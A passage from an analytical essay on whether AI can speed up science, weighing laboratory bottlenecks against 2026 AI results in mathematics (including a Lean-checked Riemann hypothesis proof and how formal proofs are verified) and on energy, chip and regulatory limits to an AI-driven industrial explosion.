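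The argument is plausible but relies heavily on hindsight. Part of the 25-year delay occurred because biologists needed many sequenced genomes and years of experiments to learn what the bacterial system did. The same researchers may keep succeeding because they have the best-equipped laboratories as well as the best ideas. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI, and Agrawal and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts help such companies raise money.

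The predicted rate of progress is 5 to 20 times the current rate. Faster desk work alone could not achieve this. The hypothetical drug takes 144 months to develop, and biology accounts for 78 of them, so removing every other delay would make development less than twice as fast. The forecast therefore depends on running many projects in parallel and on each project needing fewer or shorter experiments. Ten times as many projects would need about ten times as much laboratory space, unless AI avoided most of the failures.

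Better drugs could also shorten trials. Amodei argues that many trials are slow mainly because the drugs barely work. Suppose 40% of patients die without treatment. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a drug that cuts this to 20%, researchers need about 80 patients in each group. If the drug cuts deaths only to 36%, they need about 2,300 in each group. Recruiting patients for a trial of an excellent drug would therefore take much less time, although researchers would still have to wait to see who survives.

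Amodei doesn't expect 100 years of progress in one year, because researchers must repeat some experiments a certain number of times, and each takes a minimum amount of time. He therefore accepts Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process that can't be sped up limits the overall speedup, but he disputes how much of research will remain slow.

### How fast the slow part shrinks

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to economists' belief that weak links seriously constrain growth. But Amodei also believes in weak links, and Jones and Tonetti find that growth can explode once the last ones are gone. The two sides differ in how quickly they assume AI can remove or shorten slow tasks.

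The share of tasks that still need people shrinks initially by 1.7% a year in the simulation based on past automation, and by 4% a year in the one based on the computer industry. The table applies these rates to the 40 laboratory days of the earlier project, assuming that AI does the desk work instantly. The comparison is loose because the economists count tasks, while the table is in days.

| Yearly fall in laboratory time | Laboratory days after ten years | Speedup over the original 100 days |
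|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, as in past automation | 34 | 3.0 |
| 4%, as in the computer industry | 27 | 3.8 |
| 13% | 10 | 10 |

A tenfold speedup within ten years would require laboratory time to fall by 13% a year, about three times the computer industry's rate. That would be extraordinary for a whole field, but a laboratory that wastes most of its time on failed experiments could achieve it by choosing its experiments better. It would be much harder in fields where a single unavoidable experiment takes years.

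In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor makes the opposing assumption explicit for the whole economy, arguing that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, in which case economic growth would reach at least 30% a year by 2040. The reasoning is sound if the robots arrive, but the main evidence that they will is AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks, which may not carry over to rewiring a house or handling mice. Robots also couldn't shorten experiments that have to wait for the mice to grow.

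Current evidence supports the economists' view for most laboratory sciences, since scientists report growing backlogs and there is little sign yet that experiments in general take less time. Protein design is an exception. Amodei's forecast is still untested, because the 5–10 years it covers begin only when AI reaches the level his essay describes.

Research budgets could provide one test. If desk work and experiments are strong complements, the share of money that laboratories spend on desk work should fall as AI makes it cheaper. Something similar happened with computers. According to Jones, income from computers is still less than 5% of US output, because falling prices outweighed their spread. If laboratories instead spent a growing share of their budgets on AI while its price fell, AI would probably be replacing experiments. But the laboratories might just be taking on new kinds of desk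 work, so the test is suggestive at best.

A more direct test would count the laboratory days and experiments behind each validated result. Funders could take laboratories that work on similar problems with similar equipment and give a random subset much more AI than the rest. The records should include failed projects, since avoiding failures is the main way AI could save laboratory time. After three years, laboratory time per result would be 5% lower at the rate of past automation and 34% lower at the rate a tenfold speedup requires, a difference large enough to see even in messy records.

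## What mathematics shows about a field that needs no laboratory

Laboratories would need years to collect such records, but mathematics already offers a comparison. Mathematicians don't need specimens, patients or ethics approval, and most need little equipment besides a computer. If these requirements hold other sciences back, AI should have sped up mathematics first, and in 2026 it did. The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because computers can also check many mathematical answers, which makes it easier to train AI to find them.

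### What AI proved in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

One of the October results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics at the time. The positions of certain zeros of a function determine how regularly prime numbers occur. Mathematicians knew that these zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis says that they lie exactly on its centre line. OpenAI's model proved that there are none in the outer eighth of the strip on either side, so the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by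 at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10^16, this bound is about 10^14, while the full hypothesis would lower it to about 10^8.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the full proof six weeks later, on 20 November. He made it with the company's internal Claude models.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the broadest count of such results, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the best year had four. The earlier period averaged less than one a year, so the recent rate is at least 68 times as high.

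This ranking measures attention, which isn't quite the same as importance. The count may also include several related problems settled by a single proof. Even if only half of the 32 were counted, the rate would still be more than 30 times the old one. AI also does more than find counterexamples, which disprove a general claim with a single case. According to djbinder, these made up a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

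Evidence from less famous problems is harder to interpret. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website listing the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but some of these had been solved years earlier. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concluded in August 2026 that AI had probably sped up mathematics but that the gain was hard to measure. The number of new preprints had doubled in some areas in under a year, but that is weak evidence of their value. Results since then have made the acceleration much harder to doubt.

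### What the proofs cost

Most of the October results took very little computing. OpenAI says that an average result used the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive subscription product. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this takes 1–20 million tokens and costs $100–1,000. That agrees with OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, which reports that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost customers about $2,000.

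OpenAI used far more computing for its September proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. DeBardeleben reports that the proof took as many as 10,000 agents.

| Result | How the AI worked | Rough computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten results, August | An internal version of OpenAI's Astra model | $200 each |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Up to 10,000 agents | $1.5–3 million for each day at full strength |
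| 372 problems, October | About three hours of thinking per result | $100–1,000 each |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Months of work guided by an expert | Not published |

The Navier–Stokes figure is calculated as if every agent wrote 35 tokens a second at $50–100 per million tokens, the price implied by Leech and colleagues' estimate. Agents often wait for programs to run, so the real cost per day was probably lower. OpenAI has not published how many days the work took.

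If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, all 4,000 attempts cost $0.4–4 million, or about $1,100–11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. Another 400 problems would have cost OpenAI at most $400,000. That is a trivial sum for the company, so compute didn't limit the standard runs. It may well have limited work on the hardest problems. The October result on the Riemann hypothesis did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure and probably took much more than three hours.

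The choice of problems made a large difference. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier reported a success rate of 45%, compared with 9% in October. The model is unlikely to have got worse, so the October problems were probably harder.

Access to the models was the tightest limit for mathematicians outside the labs. At OpenAI's costs, a university department with $10,000 could have tried 10 to 100 problems, but it couldn't use the model. It also couldn't learn much from OpenAI's methods, because the company published its prompts for only ten of the proofs. Alpöge's proof also relied on models that only Anthropic could use. This is the clearest case so far of a private company's control over its models limiting scientific results elsewhere.

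### How a computer checks a proof

In a formal proof, every step follows from the basic rules of logic, and a computer usually checks the steps because there are so many. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, values these proofs for their reliability. Lean is the programming language mathematicians use most for formal proofs. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says the main reason to use Lean is its library, Mathlib, because it already contains a large body of checked mathematics.

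A user writes the statement of a theorem as one piece of code and its proof as another. A program called the kernel then checks the proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow. The kernel cannot check whether the statement means what its author intended.

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena blog, gives an example of how a theorem can be mistranslated into Lean. By Fermat's Last Theorem, a^n + b^n never equals c^n if a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. Someone might carelessly define a, b and c as "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the code for the statement, though it would reject any proof. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because if a slip makes the statement too easy, Lean will accept a proof that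 doesn't establish the intended theorem.

Buzzard therefore asks four questions about any proof in Lean:

- Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove that statement?
- Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean itself? (Lean has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through.)

Alpöge's proof passed all four tests within a day. It has 17 million lines of code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled it. Volunteers used two separate tools to confirm that it proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already examined. They also ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages, since a single bug was unlikely to affect them all. One checker finished in about 28 minutes, according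 to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Such checks sometimes need a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the machine he was using ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A computer like that is still a modest requirement compared with a clinical trial or a particle accelerator.

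People have much more to check when a theorem uses concepts that Mathlib lacks. Axiom, an AI company, formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. In November Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

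A formal proof may also differ from the written one published with it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its written proof. The Lean proof can then be right even if the written argument has a mistake. Sometimes the code covers less than the papers. On 4 December OpenAI posted six papers about four-dimensional spheres. *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that Lean checked one counterexample to the smooth Poincaré conjecture, while the papers argue that there are infinitely many.

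### Readers, credit and good questions

About 45% of the October papers came with some Lean code. For around 38 of the 290 results with code, the code did not state the main theorem. For example, one paper proves a conjecture from 1960, but according to Xena, its Lean code covers only a corollary.

People therefore had to check more than half of the papers by reading them. OpenAI withdrew three within a day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues add that 14 other proofs needed repairs, which is normal in advanced mathematics. Three withdrawals among roughly 400 papers without code is a low rate, but readers may not have found all the errors yet.

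The shortage of formal checks should ease, because AI can write Lean code too. Taylor's post links to instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow to formalise a paper. But Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a rushed attempt to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage. One obvious risk is that a wrong definition in a shared library would affect every theorem that uses it.

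People will take much longer to understand the proofs. The written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the code and a four-page note. A mathematician who read ten pages an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 12 years to finish.

Mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Many papers assume the Riemann hypothesis, and their conclusions now hold without that assumption. But the methods in a proof are often more useful than the theorem, because they may solve other problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expects some if mathematicians come to understand their new ideas.

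AI may help with this as well. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a blog post reporting that most of the October papers were hard to read, even for experts, but that someone got a better-written version of one by asking Claude. Torres describes another case. On the day Alpöge released the code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of a more general version of the hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the proof for months. Within about eight hours, several people reported problems that AI models had found in it.

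Official recognition takes longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved in late November, according to the Chinese news site 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026). The institute's rules require formal publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance. The delay affects who gets the money and when, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the theorem.

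The speed of AI has also caused disputes over credit. Hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted related work with Alpöge that built on a programme started by two other mathematicians. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observes that researchers now use Lean proofs as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written a readable explanation. Buckmaster held back one result because Lean had not finished checking it. This race rewards people for finishing the code before explaining the idea, which makes the shortage of understanding worse.

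In August, several mathematicians accused OpenAI of breaking academic norms in its papers. The company replied in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) that it took responsibility for the results and was meeting the usual standards. Deciding whom to credit is sometimes hard. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick from two earlier papers in the model's solutions to two very different problems. Sauer was "stunned" rather than angry, but a young researcher who needs citations to get a job might feel differently.

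Good problems may become scarce too. Tao (2026) compares mathematicians to people surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water. Anyone can invent endless open problems, such as finding some distant digit of pi, but very few would teach us anything. If AI solves the good ones faster than people can think of new ones, the supply will run down. Tao's worry is plausible, but solved problems also suggest new ones, and nobody has shown that AI can't help find them.

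### A small field with good records

The degree–diameter problem is to find the network with the most points in which no point has more than a given number of links (the degree) and no two points are more than a given number of steps apart (the diameter). If each point can have at most three links and any two points can be at most two steps apart, the maximum is ten points: a starting point, its three neighbours, and two more beyond each neighbour.

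The maximum is unknown for most larger cases, so volunteers keep a table of the largest network found for each of 126 combinations. A computer can check a new record by counting links and steps.

According to DeBardeleben, the table's log lists 192 record replacements in 2026 up to 7 October, about one every day and a half. They changed 80 of the 126 cells, so 112 of the new records had themselves been replaced by that date.

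DeBardeleben warns that the log is incomplete for earlier years, so the jump may look larger than it was. He also warns that the timing does not prove AI caused it. A larger network isn't necessarily more useful or interesting. But the pace is what one would expect when a program can propose a network and immediately test it without waiting for anything outside the computer.

### What carries over to laboratories

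AI developers often train models by having them attempt many problems and rewarding correct answers. This works best when a computer can tell quickly and reliably which answers are correct, as it often can in mathematics. Mathematics may therefore have advanced first more because it is easy to train on than because it needs no laboratory.

AI's success in mathematics could be due to easy checking or to the lack of experiments. Work that needs no laboratory but is hard to check can help separate these explanations. For example, models designed evaluations for METR, but its staff found none of them useful. Models are much better at writing code, which also needs no laboratory but is easier to test. This comparison is limited evidence, but it suggests that easy checking explains much of why AI became so good at mathematics. The lack of experiments would then explain why results appeared as soon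 as the models were good enough.

Biologists would get results much more slowly from a model of the same quality, because each proposal would need a laboratory test. Suppose a model proposed 4,000 treatments and 9% of them worked, the same numbers as in OpenAI's October run. At $100,000 a test, trying them all would cost $400 million, at least a hundred times what the computing for OpenAI's attempts probably cost. The hospital group that can test ten candidates a year would need 400 years. A 9% success rate is therefore much less useful in biology than in mathematics, where it is excellent because each failure costs only a few hundred dollars.

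Some work in laboratory sciences resembles mathematics, such as deriving a formula or making a simulation run faster, and AI could speed up that work just as much. Tomašev and colleagues expect progress to be "highly jagged", with fields that can check results by computer moving ahead of the rest. Other laboratory skills are harder to write down. Auffinger (2026), a mathematician who has spent much of the past decade talking to biologists, says in *Open problems, open mathematics* that their intuition for setting up an experiment "feels like witchcraft".

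The problem of choosing the right statement also arises in drug development. A protein can bind perfectly to its target and still fail to help a patient, just as a flawless Lean proof can prove the wrong theorem. Mathematicians can find such a mistake by reading the definitions, but drug developers may not find theirs until a phase 3 trial.

Mathematics has journals, referees and hiring committees like other sciences, but these institutions did not stop AI from producing results or volunteers from certifying a proof in a day. Slow publication therefore probably wasn't what held back discovery in mathematics, though we can infer little about medicine from this.

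Self-driving laboratories could provide a better comparison. A robot that makes quantum dots still has to wait eight hours for the reaction, but it can measure the light from each sample automatically. If AI soon advances much faster in such fields than in laboratory sciences whose results are hard to judge, easy checking matters more than not needing experiments. If both stay far behind mathematics, the experiments themselves are probably the main obstacle.

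## Whether energy becomes the limit in the long run

Chip factories, power plants and automated laboratories take years to build, so a shortage of any of them can limit progress for a while. Over several decades, companies can build as many as they can pay for, and governments can change their rules. The remaining limits are physical laws, how fast an economy can grow, and whatever people refuse to allow.

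Energy may well be the tightest physical limit on AI capability over that period. It is much harder to say whether energy would limit AI before politics does, because most of the argument is about machines that don't exist yet.

### How much better physics allows AI to become

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much effective compute could grow if money and regulation were no obstacle. Forethought describes it as a rough research note.

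| Source of improvement | Room left, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Better software | About 12 |
| Better chips, with current technology | About 2 |
| Better chips, in total, if they approach Landauer's limit | About 6 |
| More chips, powered by energy captured on Earth | About 5 |

To estimate how much more efficient AI software could become, Forethought compared AI training with human learning. It estimated that a person's lifetime of learning involves about 10^24 operations, and guessed that training GPT-6 would take 10^29. If each operation were equally useful, software could become 100,000 times as efficient just by matching the brain. Forethought added another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution is unlikely to have found the best way to learn. This gives a total of 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

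The second step is little more than a guess, and the first may be too generous. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent frontier training runs at around 10^26 operations. If models trained on that scale are roughly as capable as people, the gap to the brain is a factor of 100, and the midpoint falls from 12 orders of magnitude to 9, which would still be a billionfold improvement without any extra electricity.

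The estimate for current chip technology has a firmer basis. *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) models a chip's energy use as the energy to switch its transistors plus the energy to charge the wires between them. The median estimate of the limit is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, with a range of 50 to 1,000. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, chips will reach the median around 2038, about 16 years after the H100's release. It could take longer, since progress has slowed before. According to the paper, the efficiency of computing doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 but only every 2.7 years afterwards.

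A different technology could go further, until it approached Landauer's limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. Erasing a bit means forcing a memory cell that could hold either 0 or 1 into a known state. The cell then has one possible state instead of two, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the lost disorder to reappear as heat in the surroundings. The minimum energy is

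E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At a room temperature of 300 K, E is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. One joule can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits, a figure that *Bits per joule* also gives.

Forethought estimates that each operation on eight-bit numbers erases eight bits, because it takes in two numbers and produces one. Forethought rounds this up to ten bits to allow for intermediate steps, which gives about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, roughly three million times today's 10^13.

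The assumption of ten erasures per operation is the weakest part of the estimate. Ho and colleagues allow for 30 to 3,000 transistor switches per operation, and if each operation erased 1,000 bits, the possible improvement would fall to 30,000-fold. Landauer's formula also leaves out the energy lost in wires. But the limit applies only to erasing information. Reversible computers, which keep enough information to run each calculation backwards, could in principle use less energy than the limit, but nobody has built a competitive one.

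Other research suggests that AI training could become much more energy-efficient. *Energy-efficiency Limits on Training AI Systems using Learning-in-Memory* (2024) projects that hardware that learns inside its own memory could train a system with 10^15 parameters on 10^8 to 10^9 joules, about as much electricity as an average American household uses in one to ten days. This is six to seven orders of magnitude less than state-of-the-art hardware would need. The projection is theoretical, and no such system exists.

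The estimate for more chips assumes that AI's share of the world's electricity can rise a hundredfold and that solar panels on Earth can capture 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. The solar figure looks too high. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, from a series by the researcher Damon Binder, implies that covering all the world's land with panels would supply about 330 times current energy use. With the lower figure, the room for more chips falls from about 5 orders of magnitude to 4.5.

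### When AI would need all of today's electricity

The world used 31,779 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of that, and their consumption grew by 17% that year (IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*). At that rate, they would use as much as the whole world does now by around 2052. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* gives a higher figure of 788 terawatt-hours for data centres, which would bring the date forward by only three years.

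AI's electricity use is growing much faster than other uses. At full power, the 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in place at the end of 2025 would use 263 terawatt-hours a year, which is 1/121 of the world's electricity. If computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, AI's power needs will grow 121-fold in 7.7 years, matching that world total.

| Yearly gain in energy efficiency | Yearly growth in AI's power needs | When AI needs all of today's electricity |
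|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6× | Start of 2031 |
| 40%, the recent rate | 1.86× | 2033 |
| 100%, without a ceiling | 1.3× | 2044 |
| 100%, until chips are 200 times as efficient | 1.3×, then 2.6× | 2036 |

If efficiency gains have a ceiling, they can only postpone the date. While computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, a 200-fold improvement delays the date by at most 5.5 years, however quickly it arrives. Even the three-million-fold improvement that Forethought thinks possible would delay it by less than 16 years. Faster growth in capacity has a smaller effect. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, as the Stanford AI Index estimates (Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026)), the date in the second row moves from 2033 to 2031.

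This calculation is not a forecast, because money would run out before electricity. It would take about 3,600 gigawatts of data centres to use all the electricity the world generates today. At $40 billion a gigawatt, they would cost $145 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year.

The supply of electricity is growing too. Solar generation rose 30% in 2025, to 2,778 terawatt-hours, and has roughly doubled every three years since 2015, according to TaiyangNews' *Ember*. If this growth continued, solar panels alone would generate as much electricity by 2035 or 2036 as the world uses now. Energy would therefore limit AI in the 2030s only if someone could pay for data centres large enough to use that much electricity, which would probably require AI to have greatly expanded the whole economy first.

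### When robots build the power plants

In an industrial explosion, AI and robots build factories, power plants and chips, which are then used to make more robots. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that this would follow once AI can do the mental work people do, because that AI could also control machines. A $30,000 robot that works day and night in place of workers paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

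Extra factories are of little use today without people to staff them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If robots could do the work, a country could put most of its output into more factories and robots. Binder used government tables of what 402 American industries bought from each other in 2017 to calculate how fast such an economy could grow with no new technology. Its physical output would double roughly every year, or every 20 months if people consumed half of it.

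Energy is the slowest industry to expand. Binder measures each industry by its payback time, which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. For an economy powered by solar panels, Binder estimates a payback time of 1.6 years for electricity, 29 days for machine tools and 10 days for computing (part 4). No industry can keep growing faster than its payback time allows, and every other industry needs electricity, so electricity limits how fast they can all keep growing.

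Growth would also start slowly, because today's economy makes few of the necessary machines. *The AI industrial explosion, part 2* estimates that electricity output would take four to five years to double after full automation, but only about two more to double again. Free energy would raise the maximum growth rate by about 30% over what today's energy sources allow, and then the supply of steel and machine tools would limit growth.

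Part 4 then estimates how fast energy production could grow with better technology. Ordinary solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, mostly because manufacturers build them to last for decades. A panel made of thin plastic film and designed to last one year might take ten days to generate the energy used to make it, its batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line. With factories and delays included, energy supply could double in ten days to a month.

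These figures are conjecture. The design needs a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale and a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Scaling it up to about five times the world's present energy use would also exhaust the known reserves of iodine and caesium, unless engineers found substitutes.

### Objections to the industrial explosion

Some readers of *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* think chips, rather than energy, would be the slowest step. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that producers can make up for long lead times by starting more factories. But the tables record averages for whole industries, and a payback time of ten days for computing is hard to reconcile with advanced chip factories that take two to three years to build. In part 4, Binder accepts that chips and other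 complex machinery could be a tighter limit than energy.

Heat is a more distant problem. In *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, Hein and Rudelle (2020) argue that it limits the size of the economy even without greenhouse gases, since all the energy people use ends up as heat. World energy use is now about 1/7,600 of the sunlight Earth absorbs. If it reached 1%, the waste heat would warm the planet about two-thirds as strongly as a doubling of carbon dioxide. Energy use would reach that level in 190 years if it grew 2.3% a year, or in just over six years if it doubled every year. Nuclear fusion would add to this heat, while solar panels would add little because Earth would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway.

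The premise may also fail. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but very little about how likely it is. That criticism is fair, because the tables can't show whether AI will learn to run a steelworks. Epoch AI's review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) weighed nine counterarguments and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. It still concluded that nobody should be highly confident of explosive growth, partly because regulation and physical bottlenecks are hard to predict.

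Regulation could greatly slow the growth of electricity output even if it only delayed new equipment. In Binder's model, if people save half of output, electricity output doubles in 4.3 years when new equipment takes six months to come into use, and in 5.8 years when it takes a year. Each extra year of waiting therefore adds about three years to the doubling time. If that relationship held well beyond the range Binder modelled, a three-year wait for permits and grid connections would stretch the first doubling to about 12 years.

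Construction times already differ greatly between countries with the same technology. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that a new factory can take as little as six to nine months to build in China but more than two years in most Western countries. One of the questions in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* is whether authoritarian governments would have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion.

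### Whether rules outlast shortages

Binder expects the biggest constraints to be "political rather than physical". The general argument is that a shortage raises prices, which attracts people who can relieve it. But companies can't legally issue more permits, even if one is worth billions. They can pay for lobbying or for benefits to local residents, but this may not win the residents' consent, as Prologis found in Trenton.

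History only partly supports this view. Solar power fits it well, since governments and companies spent heavily and generation has grown more than tenfold since 2015. But the investment that high prices attract may not work, because some physical limits have persisted despite money and effort. According to part 4, the best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the theoretical minimum energy, and that ratio has barely changed in decades. Manufacturers still make titanium by the same energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

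Rules have also lasted for decades. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban was still in force in 2025, when President Trump ordered regulators to lift it. Airlines flew Concorde from 1976 to 2003, so the technology existed, although high fuel costs would have kept the market small even without the ban.

Embryo research was limited first by a physical barrier and later by a rule. In 1979 an American ethics board proposed a 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory, and Britain made this limit law in 1990. For decades the rule had little effect, because nobody could keep embryos alive that long. In 2016 two teams kept them alive for 12 to 13 days and then stopped because of the rule.

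Nuclear power shows how much political choice can matter when the technology is the same. France raised the nuclear share of its electricity from less than a tenth in 1974 to about three-quarters by 1990. American regulators approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012. Regulation was only part of the reason. American electricity demand was also growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and reactors had become very expensive.

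These few well-known cases can't show which kind of limit usually lasts longer. They suggest that factory shortages tend to ease within years or decades, while limits set by chemistry can last as long as any legal rule. Rules can change very quickly, as many did in the pandemic, but they can also outlast several generations of technology if changing them would benefit only a few people.

Applying this to an industrial explosion is conjecture. Binder argues that restraint would be unstable, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer and better armed than its rivals. The embryo rule lasted in many countries partly because breaking it offered no such advantage. If the gains from automation are as large as Binder calculates, political limits would probably delay the explosion in some countries without stopping it everywhere, and energy or chips would then limit its speed.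 If the gains are modest, or voters see little of them, local bans and slow permits could delay construction for decades while energy remains plentiful.

An industrial explosion could help science but speed it up far less than it speeds up industry. Robots could build more microscopes, incubators and automated laboratories, which would shorten the queues for them. But the economy Binder describes can grow without automating doctors or doing any medical research. If its output doubled every year, it would grow 32-fold during a clinical trial that followed patients for five years.
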